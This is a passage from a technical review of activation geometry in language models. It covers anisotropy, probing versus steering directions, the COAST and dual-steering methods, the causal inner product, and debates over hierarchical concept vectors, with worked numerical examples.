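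The effective dimension also measures how much concentration of measure weakens. For zero-mean Gaussian activations, the squared length has mean tr Σ and variance 2 tr(Σ²), so its relative standard deviation is √(2/d_eff). That is 2% with 4,096 equal variances and 71% in the lopsided case. The inner product of two independent activations has a standard deviation of √tr(Σ²), which is 1/√d_eff of the average squared length. This ratio is 0.016 in the equal case and 0.5 in the lopsided one. In the lopsided case, activations therefore don't concentrate in a thin shell, and random pairs are often far from perpendicular.

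A low effective dimension means that a few directions dominate the variance, but the network may still store information in the others. In the lopsided case, removing the single large direction brings the effective dimension of the remainder back to 4,095. A concept direction may well lie in this low-variance remainder, where the textbook picture still holds.

### The difference of means and the Fisher discriminant

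Unequal variance also makes the direction for reading a concept differ from the direction for changing it. For example, suppose each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances 100 and 1, and the mean difference between examples with and without the concept is Δμ = (1, 1). The concept shifts both numbers equally, but the first has ten times the standard deviation of the second.

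A probe with weights w scores the two classes w·Δμ apart on average, and within each class the scores have a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). What matters for reading is the ratio:

$$\text{separation} = \frac{w \cdot \Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}$$

Along the difference of means, w = (1, 1), the separation is 2/√101, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The direction with the largest separation is the Fisher discriminant, w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, which here divides each number's difference in means by its variance. This gives w = (0.01, 1) and a separation of 1.01/√1.01, or about 1.0 standard deviations.

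Rescaling each number to variance 1 shows why this is the best probe. The noise is then the same in every direction, so the best probe points along the difference of means. Converting it back to the original units gives Σ⁻¹Δμ.

| Direction | Separation | Accuracy with bell-curve classes |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (1, 1) | 0.20 | 54% |
| Partly corrected (0.34, 1) | 0.38 | 57% |
| Fisher discriminant (0.01, 1) | 1.00 | 69% |

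The difference of means therefore hardly beats guessing when used to read the concept from activations, even though it points exactly along the average change the concept makes.

Steering aims to change an activation as the presence of the concept would, so the noise matters differently than it does when telling two classes apart. Adding (1, 1) to every activation without the concept gives them the same distribution as activations with the concept, noise included. Adding (0.01, 1) shifts the second number correctly but barely moves the first. Whether that works depends on which number the later layers use, as in the film review example, so the difference of means, (1, 1), is safer when we don't know.

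A probe may even put weight on a number that carries no information about the concept. Suppose the first number in an activation is sentiment plus noise and the second is the same noise alone. The probe (1, −1) cancels the noise and recovers sentiment exactly. But sentiment changes only the first number, so if we steer by adding (1, −1), half of what we add has nothing to do with sentiment.

Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014 that multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance of the activations converts them into the other kind of vector. In the two-number example, (0.01, 1) becomes (100 × 0.01, 1 × 1) = (1, 1), the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker use this result to explain why probing and steering can favour different directions.

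Their experiment varies the strength of the correction, as the table does. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse, so they used (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ in place of Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for unequal variance, and a very large λ gives back the difference of means. The middle row of the table uses a λ equal to the average variance, 50.5. They compared directions at a fixed side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences. Otherwise, a direction could look better only because it disturbed the model more.

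They repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of depth, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probing directions were.

For sentiment, however, a partly corrected direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means at the main layer. The gain shrank or vanished when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering, so some of it may be due to the choice of texts rather than to sentiment itself.

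### When the difference of means follows the spread

With unlimited, well-balanced examples, the difference of means follows the concept however unequal the variances are. Real data sets are neither.

Sampling error is the simpler problem. If we estimate each class mean from n examples, the estimated difference between the means for a number with standard deviation σ is off by about σ√(2/n). In the two-number example with 100 examples per class, the error is 1.41 in the first number and 0.14 in the second. The true difference is 1 in both, so the estimate for the first number could easily have the wrong sign. Reducing its error to 0.14 would take 10,000 examples per class.

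The difference of means picks up any topic imbalance between the classes, however much data is used. If most of the positive film reviews are about comedies, it contains a comedy direction as well. Xenos and colleagues tested this by drawing about 90% of the examples for ten AxBench concepts from one cluster of topics. They built steering vectors from these examples, centred on the average of the class means. The cosine between the vector and the topic direction rose to 0.85, and the steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. When they removed the topic direction by hand, the score returned to 0.583. Centring therefore removes a mean that all classes share, but not a difference in topic between them.

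Their own method recovers most of the lost performance without topic labels. It finds directions along which the target class has more scatter than the other classes on average, and projects the steering vector onto them. On the skewed data, the method scored 0.543, and the projected vector's cosine with the topic direction was only 0.07.

A moderate correction for variance can improve a steering vector because it suppresses directions in which the estimated difference mostly reflects noise or topic. The full Fisher correction tends to make the vector worse because it also suppresses real effects of the concept that lie along noisy directions.

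### COAST and the cost of moving an activation

Even the right vector has to be applied in a way that does the least harm to everything else. COAST, the method in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), treats this as an optimisation problem in which the unequal spread of activations determines how heavily changes are penalised.

COAST rescales an activation x to length 1 and looks for a new activation x′, also of length 1, that has a chosen cosine similarity γ with the concept direction s. Many points meet these conditions. In three dimensions, they form a circle around s, like a line of latitude around a pole. COAST tries to find the point that disturbs other concepts least.

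If f is the direction of another concept, steering changes the reading along f by f·(x′ − x). Collateral damage is the average square of this change over all the other concepts:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[(f\cdot(x'-x))^2\big] = (x'-x)^\top M\,(x'-x), \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[f f^\top]$$

Nobody has a list of all the concepts in a network, so Nguyen and colleagues replace M with a matrix they can measure. They take 100,000 token activations from ordinary web text, rescale each to length 1, and average the products hhᵀ, where h is a rescaled activation, to get the second-moment matrix. This matrix heavily penalizes movement along directions in which natural activations have large values.

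When M treats all directions alike, J is proportional to the squared distance between x and x′, so the nearest point on the circle minimises J. That point lies in the plane of x and s, and spherical interpolation reaches it. Nguyen and colleagues prove that spherical interpolation is also optimal in two cases where the aim is to minimise the worst possible damage instead of the average. In one, other concepts may point anywhere perpendicular to s, and in the other they may overlap with s slightly. COAST can improve on spherical interpolation when M weights directions unequally.

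For example, let s = (0, 0, 1), x = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and γ = 0.6. Spherical interpolation gives (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), which shrinks the first two numbers of x by the same proportion. Now suppose we weight squared changes in the first number 100 times as heavily as those in the second. The point (0.6, 0.53, 0.6) has the same length and the same cosine with s, but it shrinks only the second number. The weighted sum of squared changes in those two numbers falls from 1.47 to 0.07.

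This advantage almost disappears on benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues compared COAST with spherical interpolation on six knowledge and reasoning tests of about 100 questions each, and averaged the results over a range of steering strengths.

| Model | Spherical interpolation | COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 71.41% | 71.39% |
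| Gemma-2-9B-it | 71.88% | 72.17% |

No difference exceeds 0.4 points, or about two questions out of 600. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, COAST came out 0.3 to 2.3 points ahead in all four models. That could be a real effect on longer reasoning, but 100 questions are too few to tell.

The results may have been close partly because the experiments took only a single step of descent from the spherical solution, whereas the proof that COAST finds the optimum assumes a continuous descent. With the experiments' settings, one step undoes at most about 60% of the movement along the most heavily penalized direction, and very little along a direction penalized a hundredth as much.

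Second, both methods steered weakly. Each token's target cosine with s was the magnitude of its original cosine multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. An activation with an original cosine of 0.1 could therefore end up between −0.1 and 0.1, and spherical interpolation would rotate it by less than 12 degrees. With changes this small, neither method had much opportunity to do damage that the other could avoid.

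Nguyen and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as collateral damage rises. In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between J and accuracy was below −0.9 on every benchmark as they varied the steering strength. But stronger steering both moves activations further and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of distance would correlate with accuracy. The weighting is justified only if J predicts accuracy better than the plain squared distance does.

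### Is variance a good measure of what matters?

COAST assumes that disturbing a direction harms the model most when activations along it are large. One argument for this is that a concept the network uses often and strongly contributes a lot to the second-moment matrix, so a high value along a direction may indicate that many computations depend on it.

An equally natural argument supports the opposite weighting. Activations regularly vary by large amounts along high-variance directions, and the network presumably tolerates this. In the two-number example, moving the first number by 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation, while moving the second by 1 is a full standard deviation. By this argument, the second move is riskier because its result is more unusual, yet COAST would penalize the first 100 times as much.

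The little direct evidence favours COAST. In Aparin and Gaintseva's few tilting runs, high-variance directions raised perplexity about twice as much as random ones.

Neither argument accounts for how a direction affects the model's output. For a small change δ to an activation, the change in the model's predictions is approximately ½ δᵀGδ, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The matrix G describes how strongly the output responds to each direction, and it does not include the variance of the activations. If later layers do not use the first number in our example, changing it does no harm, whatever its variance.

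*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) argues that a steering vector's effect depends on its projection through the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token. If the difference of means projects poorly onto the output, steering along it fails even when the concept is present in the activations.

Variance can also fail to reflect the behaviour of interest. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), the direction of greatest variance in the activations was nearly perpendicular to the direction along which the tested behaviour varied. A variance-based penalty would give little protection to such a behaviour, or to a concept that rarely appears in web text but matters a great deal when it does, such as a drug interaction.

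Another problem is that COAST's matrix is not centred, so it includes the activations' shared mean as well as their variance. For activations of length 1 with an average cosine of 0.75, three quarters of the total weight in the matrix comes from the mean, which is the same for every input and so doesn't distinguish one input from another. Moving activations along the mean may still be harmful, but a large mean is not evidence of that. Centring the matrix would change the penalties considerably.

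Sadeghi and Becker's side-effect measure avoids these problems because it assesses damage through the output. However, it covers only neutral sentences and must be measured again for every vector, whereas a second-moment matrix needs computing only once per layer.

### Where anisotropy comes from

Researchers have disagreed about whether anisotropy comes from the transformer architecture or depends on training, and the disagreement is mostly about the shared mean. Every steering method would have to account for anisotropy if it came from the architecture, while people would need to measure it in each model if it depended on training.

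According to the older explanation, rare words cause anisotropy. At each step, training raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all the others. A rare token is almost always among the others, so training repeatedly pushes its vector in much the same direction. Gao and colleagues proposed a version of this explanation in 2019. In 2021, Biś and colleagues found that subtracting the mean made the vectors spread almost evenly, which is consistent with a common drift.

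Rare tokens can't fully explain anisotropy. Godey and colleagues reasoned that if they did, models without rare tokens would have little of it. They measured average cosines in character- and byte-level language models, and every model had significant values in at least one layer. The models that used only characters or bytes for both input and output seemed to have even higher values than the rest. Most Transformers trained on speech and images were anisotropic too.

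Godey and colleagues looked for the cause of anisotropy in the attention modules. An attention module computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and a large inner product between one token's query and another's key makes the first token attend to the second. The researchers fed random inputs to an untrained layer and added the same vector to all of them. As they made this vector longer, attention became sharper, focusing on fewer tokens. In checkpoints from the training of a BERT model, the average query and the average key drifted into similar or opposite directions while attention sharpened. They argue that training favours sharp attention and that a shared mean helps produce it.

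That mechanism is plausible, but it does not make anisotropy inherent, and their own data include exceptions. Two image transformers, MiT and ViT, had average cosines that were near zero and low throughout, respectively. Machina and Mercer (2024) show in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the larger Pythia language models have evenly spread embeddings. They trace this to the final normalisation layer, which training adjusts towards an even spread. This result refutes the claim that transformers are always anisotropic, but it is less informative about steering, which usually takes place in middle layers, before the final normalisation is applied.

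Godey and colleagues also argue that a common drift doesn't always explain anisotropy, because in some models the length of the mean activation did not correlate with the average cosine across layers. That missing correlation doesn't rule out a common drift. The average cosine depends on the mean's share of the activations' squared length, and activations tend to get longer in later layers, so the mean can grow while its share falls. When activations are rescaled to length 1, their average cosine cannot be high unless they share a mean.

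*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), the newest account, also covers unequal variance. It starts from the idea that activations lie near a curved surface, which is almost flat close to any point. An activation at a small distance t from such a point is displaced by about t along the flat directions, but by only about t² in the directions into which the surface bends. The update to a layer's weights is proportional to the activations that enter it, so training mostly strengthens the layer's response to the flat directions. Those directions then influence the output more and receive still larger updates.

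Token frequency makes this stronger. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of frequent tokens moved less between checkpoints than those of rare tokens. The correlation between log frequency and distance from the average position was about −0.5. That keeps t small for the most common tokens. The pattern was weak or absent in EuroBERT, a multilingual model with a different training task.

Bernas and colleagues tested the idea on ten models. They identified the main directions of variation in activations from early in training and compared the size of the updates along them with updates along an equal number of perpendicular directions. Updates along the main directions were often ten or more times as large per dimension early in training, but the difference was smaller later.

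Part of this result follows from how the update is computed, because an update proportional to the activations tends to be large in directions where the activations vary a lot. The result supports the claim that unequal spread reinforces itself once it exists, but it can't show what created the imbalance or that the curved surface explains it.

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger batches (more examples per update) consistently raised a model's effective rank, while weaker weight decay (a smaller penalty on large weights) substantially lowered it. Neither change consistently affected performance.

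A more even spread may not be an improvement. Mickus and others, cited by Bernas and colleagues, argued in 2024 that a perfectly even spread can conflict with grouping activations into clusters and separating them with linear classifiers. In the same year, Rudman and Eickhoff found that keeping or increasing anisotropy during training often improved a model's performance on later tasks.

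## What orthogonal concept vectors show, and what whitening does to them

Any two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Papers on concept directions often report this for the vectors of two unrelated concepts and take it as a sign that the network keeps the concepts apart, but the finding needs a baseline. Some of the best-known results also come from whitened vectors, and whitening pushes angles towards 90 degrees.

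### The cosine to expect by chance

Take two random unit vectors u and v in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely. We can turn the coordinate axes until u lies along the first one, and the cosine between the vectors is then just v's first coordinate. That coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of v's coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. Therefore

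$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] = 0, \qquad \text{standard deviation of } \cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Gemma-2B, a small Google model used in several of the studies below, has d = 2,048, so cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of 0.022. A cosine of 0.03 between its vectors for "animal" and "French" would be consistent with chance, while a cosine of 0.2 would be nine standard deviations from zero. Comparing 27 concepts gives 351 pairs, and the largest cosine expected by chance among them is around 0.065.

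A large cosine is therefore evidence that two vectors are related, but a cosine near zero is weak evidence of anything unless we would expect a different value by chance.

### Probes, steering vectors and the causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch, whose theorem connecting probes with steering vectors came up in the first section, work at the very last step of a language model. There the model has one activation λ for the text so far and one output vector γ(y) for each token y, and it gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). The log-odds between two words are then

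$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

They define a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as king and queen or man and woman. If the differences γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) point the same way, their common direction is a linear probe. This follows from the formula, because the log-odds between the two words in each pair equal the product of λ with that direction, times a positive factor.

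A steering vector must also raise the log-odds of the target concept without changing any concept that can vary independently of it. Park, Choe and Veitch call such a pair of concepts causally separable. For example, gender and English-or-French are separable because all four combinations exist (king, queen, roi, reine). English-or-French and English-or-Russian are not, because no word can be both French and Russian.

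A small example with two-dimensional output vectors shows how the two conditions come apart.

| Word | Output vector |
|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) |
| roi | (1, 1) |
| reine | (2, 1) |

The gender difference is (1, 0) in both languages, and the language difference is (1, 1) for both genders, so both concepts are perfectly linear. But adding the gender probe (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds of both "queen" and "roi" over "king" by 1, so it also steers the model toward French. Adding (1, −1) raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged, so (1, −1) is the gender steering vector.

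The probe and the steering vector differ here because the two concepts are not perpendicular. But the angle between them depends on the coordinates, which training does not fix. If we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the inverse transpose of A, all the products λ·γ(y) stay the same. So the predictions don't change, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes, but the angles between concept vectors do. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

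Park, Choe and Veitch choose the inner product by stipulating that causally separable concepts are perpendicular under it. They call any inner product ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb with this property a causal inner product, and they prove that M then turns probes into steering vectors. For a concept W with probe γ_W, the vector Mγ_W has a zero ordinary dot product with the probe of every concept separable from W, as a steering vector for W must. If d − 1 of those probes point in independent directions, only one direction meets this condition, so Mγ_W must point in the steering direction.

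To estimate M, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept reveals little about a separable one. Learning that a word is French, say, hardly helps to guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption narrows M down but leaves d numbers free, and they have no principle for choosing them. They take the simplest option,

$$M = \operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$$

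where the covariance runs over the output vectors of the whole vocabulary. Using this inner product is the same as whitening the output vectors and measuring angles in the usual way.

In the four-word example, the variances of the two coordinates are 0.5 and 0.25 and their covariance is 0.25. Multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse of that matrix gives (4, −4), which points along the steering vector (1, −1). (Haufe's conversion from the previous section multiplies a probe by the covariance of the *activations*. The two recipes agree in general only if activations spread widely where output vectors spread narrowly.)

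### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most were grammatical, such as singular and plural, and the rest included gender and four pairs of languages. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. For 26 of the concepts, the difference between the two words in a pair lined up with the direction computed from the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as bus and seats.

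The directions also worked as probes and, once converted, as steering vectors. The French-to-Spanish direction separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, but the gender direction did not. Adding the gender steering vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. It barely changed the odds of "King" over "king".

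The steering experiment adds a vector after the last layer, so it changes the log-odds between two given words by a fixed amount, whatever the text. The result therefore tests how the output vectors are arranged. It doesn't show how later layers would respond to an activation steered partway through the network.

Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, as the chance baseline predicts. The exceptions formed blocks of related concepts, such as verb forms and language pairs. The overlap within these blocks is partly arithmetic, because English-to-French and French-to-German both involve French words. If E, F and G are the average vectors of three unrelated groups of words, perpendicular and equally long, the differences F − E and G − F have a cosine of −0.5. The overlap between capitalisation and some of the language pairs is more informative, because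 German capitalises all nouns while French and Spanish have similar rules to each other.

Park, Choe and Veitch were surprised that the ordinary inner product did nearly as well as the whitened one on LLaMA-2. They suspect that initialisation or training had already spread the model's output vectors fairly evenly. Whitening still helped with some concepts. For example, the direction from common to rare words had large ordinary inner products with many concepts that should be separable from it, and whitening made these products much smaller. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary inner product failed to reflect meaning, but the whitened one still worked. Gemma-2B therefore provides stronger evidence for whitening than LLaMA-2, the model used in the main experiments.

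### Hierarchies and polytopes

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite, and no set of word pairs differs only in being an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such concepts by giving each one a vector with a definite length. Ideally, every animal word has the same positive inner product with the animal vector, and every other word has an inner product of zero. If "dog" had a larger inner product than "cat", steering towards animals would also raise the odds of "dog" relative to "cat".

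The same idea leads to predictions about hierarchies. Steering towards animals should not change the odds of a mammal against a bird, so the animal vector should be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. For a parent concept with vector p and a child concept with vector c, such as animal and mammal, the theory predicts

$$p \cdot (c - p) = 0$$

The child vector is then the parent vector plus a perpendicular refinement. Alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form a polytope, a solid with one corner for each.

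Park and colleagues tested this on whitened output vectors from Gemma-2B, using 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They fitted each category's vector on 70% of its words. The held-out words had projections near 1, as predicted, and random words had projections near 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words' projections also fell to about 0. This is good evidence that words in a category share a direction, since a vector fitted to noise would not give held-out words projections near 1.

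### Random categories form the same patterns

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) argues, however, that the perpendicular differences and polytopes are trivial in high dimensions. The paper repeats the plots with made-up categories of about a hundred unrelated words each, including one that contains "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". These categories look just as perpendicular and form the same polytopes. Replacing Gemma's output vectors with a random matrix gives the same results for the animal categories.

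Three points that don't lie on one line form a triangle, and four that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. Similarly, five category averages in 2,048 dimensions will practically always form a 4-simplex, the next polytope in the series. A reader of an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, got such polytopes from words drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary, but noticed that their corners lay closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. This is consistent with unrelated vectors partly cancelling when averaged. A polytope's size may therefore carry information about meaning, even though its shape does not.

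Whitening explains much of the rest. Suppose the vocabulary has only six tokens, a to f, and that their whitened vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. We declare {a, b, c} to be a category, with {a} and {b} as two of its subcategories, and represent each category by the average of its members. The parent is p = (a + b + c)/3 and the first child is c₁ = a. Then

$$p\cdot c_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad p\cdot p = \tfrac{3}{9} = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad p\cdot(c_1-p)=0$$

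The prediction holds exactly, even though we made up the hierarchy. The other relations hold too. The parent has the same product with a as with b, so p·(a − b) = 0. In general, the average of a set of n tokens has squared length 1/n, and its product with the average of any subset is also 1/n. The critique's version of this example uses sums instead of averages. With sums, p·c₁ is 1 and p·p is 3, so the prediction fails, although the point of the example stands.

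In practice, Park and colleagues subtract the mean before whitening. Six independent vectors then add up to zero, so they can't stay perpendicular. They become the corners of a regular solid in five dimensions, with a cosine of −0.2 between each pair. The relations still hold, because centring lowers both p·c₁ and p·p from 1/3 to 1/6 if we keep the scale.

A real model has far more tokens than dimensions (about 256,000 against 2,048 in Gemma-2B), so whitening can't make all the output vectors perpendicular. But it makes the variance equal in every direction, which raises the effective dimension to the full 2,048. By the formula in the previous section, the typical cosine between two output vectors is then about 1/√2048, or 0.022, as long as their lengths don't differ too much. The same reasoning applies to any vocabulary and model, trained or not.

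### Separating the hierarchy from shared words

High dimension alone can't explain why the parent vector p is perpendicular to c − p, the difference between child and parent. If p and c were unrelated vectors of equal length, they would be nearly perpendicular to each other, and p would have a cosine of about −0.71 with c − p. That cosine is zero only when p · c = |p|², which holds in the six-token example because the parent average includes the child's tokens.

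Park replied to the critique with new controls. When he replaced each parent with a random one, the cosine was no longer near zero. When he kept the categories but shuffled the output vectors, so that a parent might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "France" and its child "dog" and "sandwich", the cosine stayed near zero. Shared words alone were thus enough to produce the pattern, as the critique had implied. When he estimated parent and child from separate sets of words, the pattern disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

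The last control answers the objection that the result is trivial by showing that Gemma's representations of mammal words share a component with those of other animal words, even when no word appears in both sets. One of the critique's authors called the new shuffling controls much better but was still worried about what the geometry means for steering.

The result is still weaker evidence than it seems that models represent hierarchies in a special way. If the parent vector p is the average of its words, and the children divide those words among them, then the differences c − p have a mean of zero when weighted by the size of each child, and so do their dot products with p. A cosine that is zero on average therefore follows from having a stable category average. But the theory could gain support if the cosines for individual children cluster tightly around zero.

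### Should joy and sadness point in opposite directions?

The critique also objects that the vectors for joy and sadness were perpendicular in its plots. Because the emotions are opposites, one would expect their vectors to point in opposite directions. A transformation that hides this opposition seems a poor basis for steering in both directions.

Park pointed out that the plot contained no information about the joy vector, because its axes came from sadness and from all emotions together. When he estimated both vectors from the critics' word lists, their cosine was 0.22, which is ten standard deviations above chance and in the opposite direction from what the critics expected.

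A positive value makes sense for such concepts. The sadness vector distinguishes sad words from all other words, including "toaster". Joy and sadness words are both emotion words, and a sentence like "When she heard the news she felt great" makes both "joy" and "sadness" more likely than "toaster". The hierarchy paper made a similar argument to the critics, that some contexts should favour both. The difference between the two vectors gives the direction that contrasts joy with sadness, and one can steer either way along it.

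So the objection counts against the common habit of reading cosines as similarity of meaning, not against steering. Under the causal inner product, the cosine can be near zero both for unrelated concepts and for concepts that a speaker would call opposites.

### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

If the hierarchical pattern is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Park and colleagues derived it from the requirement that a concept vector change only its own concept, so pushing towards "animal" should not affect the choice between mammals and birds. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose a simpler explanation, that the pattern comes from which words appear near each other in text.

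They start by observing that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy co-occur more often than their individual frequencies would predict. This excess is larger for "tree" and "plant" than for "tree" and "organism", and in their fit it shrinks by a factor of about 3.4 with each step along the hierarchy. Word vectors from word2vec, an older method, depend almost entirely on such co-occurrences, so the fit predicts their geometry.

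Nava and Wyart prove that if the excess depends only on distance in a regular tree and falls with every step, the main directions of variation follow the hierarchy from coarse to fine. For organisms, all words have nearly the same value along the first direction, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They compared this prediction with thousands of 15-word trees taken from WordNet. Both word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's output vectors matched it far better than vectors with shuffled labels did. For Gemma, this held with and without whitening.

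They then ran the parent-and-child test on artificial vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence curve. The cosines clustered near zero, as in Gemma, and moved well away from zero when they shuffled the parents. The clustering was imperfect even without noise, so on this account the co-occurrence statistics make the refinements only approximately perpendicular.

This shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern. The theory doesn't cover how transformers learn, so it doesn't show that Gemma acquired the pattern this way. The vectors remain just as useful, because the output vectors directly determine the word probabilities at a model's last step, however they arose. But someone who finds a hierarchy among concept vectors can no longer cite it as evidence that the network has a mechanism for hierarchies.

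### Dual steering

Members of the same group later pointed out a limitation of the causal inner product. It preserves the log-odds between selected words, such as "King" over "king", but a steering vector can leave those odds unchanged and still move probability from both words to an unrelated one. The inner product also uses the same matrix for every text, although the same steering vector has different effects when the model is choosing between "father" and "uncle" than when it is choosing between "build" and "operate".

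Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, measure distance by the change in the model's predictions instead. The softmax is the step that turns the products λ·γ(y) into probabilities. For each activation λ they define a second set of coordinates, the average output vector weighted by the current probabilities:

$$\phi(\lambda) = \sum_y P(y\mid\lambda)\,\gamma(y)$$

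Ordinary steering with a probe β replaces λ by λ + tβ. Dual steering looks for the activation whose *average output vector* has moved along β:

$$\phi(\lambda_t) = \phi(\lambda_0) + t\beta$$

The reasoning is that a probe is the same kind of object as the output vectors, so adding it to an activation mixes two kinds of object. The same problem came up with the change of units in the first section.

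They prove that this choice changes the model's predictions least among all activations λ that give the probe a chosen score, β·λ = c. The change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution to the new one. Up to a term that doesn't depend on λ, this divergence is A(λ) − λ·φ(λ₀), where A is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. The gradient of A is φ(λ), so at the minimum φ(λ) − φ(λ₀) must be a multiple of β, which is the dual steering rule.

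With a further assumption, the result also applies to other concepts. Suppose the vocabulary consists of counterfactual pairs and neutral words, and the target concept splits every pair in the same proportion. The divergence is then the sum of a part for the target concept, which is constant once we fix the score, and a part for everything else. Minimising the total therefore minimises the off-target effect.

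In a simple example, a model completes "He is my" with "father", "mother" or "friend", and the output vectors for these words are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), respectively. The gender probe is β = (1, 0), and we steer until "mother" is as likely as "father".

| Method | Added to the activation | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Adding the probe | (2.08, 0) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
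| Fixed causal inner product | (2.08, −1.04) | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |
| Dual steering | (2.08, −1.50) | 45% | 45% | 10% |

Adding the probe triples the probability of "friend", a word unrelated to gender. Whitening removes most of this increase, and dual steering removes all of it.

In general, no formula gives the new activation in one step, so Park, Nief and colleagues take many small ones. Each solves

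$$\operatorname{Cov}[\gamma\mid\lambda]\,\Delta\lambda = \varepsilon\beta$$

where the covariance weights each word by its current probability. This is also the matrix G from the previous section, which describes how strongly predictions respond to a small change. The causal inner product uses the same formula with all words weighted equally, so it is the special case of a model that has no idea what comes next.

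When the model is almost certain that the next word is one of a few, the covariance is close to zero in other directions and the equation may have no solution. If "father" and "uncle" have nearly all the probability, for instance, no small step leads towards "mother". Park, Nief and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix before solving. With this change, steering first makes the model less certain, until "mother" has a noticeable probability.

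They tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, with concepts such as English-to-French and a verb's base form to its third-person form, and on the image-text model MetaCLIP-2. Dual steering and adding the probe both raised the target concept's probability to nearly 1. At the same target probability, dual steering kept more of the total probability on the counterfactual pairs and changed the distribution and ranking of everything else less. In one sentence that called for a verb such as "maintain", adding the probe first shifted much of the probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved it directly to "maintains" and "operates". They report the gains, which vary a good deal in size, as curves for each concept and give no overall figure.

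Dual steering is designed to minimise a quantity close to one of these three measures, so an advantage on that measure is expected. The other two are more independent. The theorem also assumes that the probe measures the concept correctly at every activation with a given score, including activations far from its training data, and this isn't guaranteed for real probes.

Ordinary addition did nearly as well in some cases, often when the vector was a difference of means between activations. Such a vector is the same kind of object as an activation, so the argument about mixing two kinds does not apply. For several concepts, adding it kept the total probability of the counterfactual pairs steady and barely changed the off-target distribution, although the ranking of other words could still shift. People who steer language models also usually add a difference of means, typically in the middle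 layers, where no softmax over words follows directly. Park, Nief and colleagues leave the geometry of those layers to future work.

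## Whether a working probe or steering vector identifies a concept's direction

Most claims about concept directions rest on a probe that detects the concept or a vector that steers it. Both kinds of evidence need to be compared with a chance baseline, as does the finding that two vectors are nearly perpendicular. With thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can fit meaningless labels, and many different vectors can steer the same behaviour.

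### Fitting random labels

A linear probe in d dimensions has d weights w and a threshold, so it has d + 1 numbers to choose. To fit a set of labels, write y = 1 for examples with the concept and y = −1 for the others, and look for a w and a constant b with

$$w\cdot x_i + b = y_i \quad \text{for every example } i$$

A linear probe in d dimensions has d + 1 unknowns (d weights and a bias), and each example gives one equation. With up to d + 1 examples, the probe can therefore fit any labels, provided that no example lies in the flat space through the others. For instance, a probe on 512 examples in 4,096 dimensions can fit coin-flip labels perfectly.

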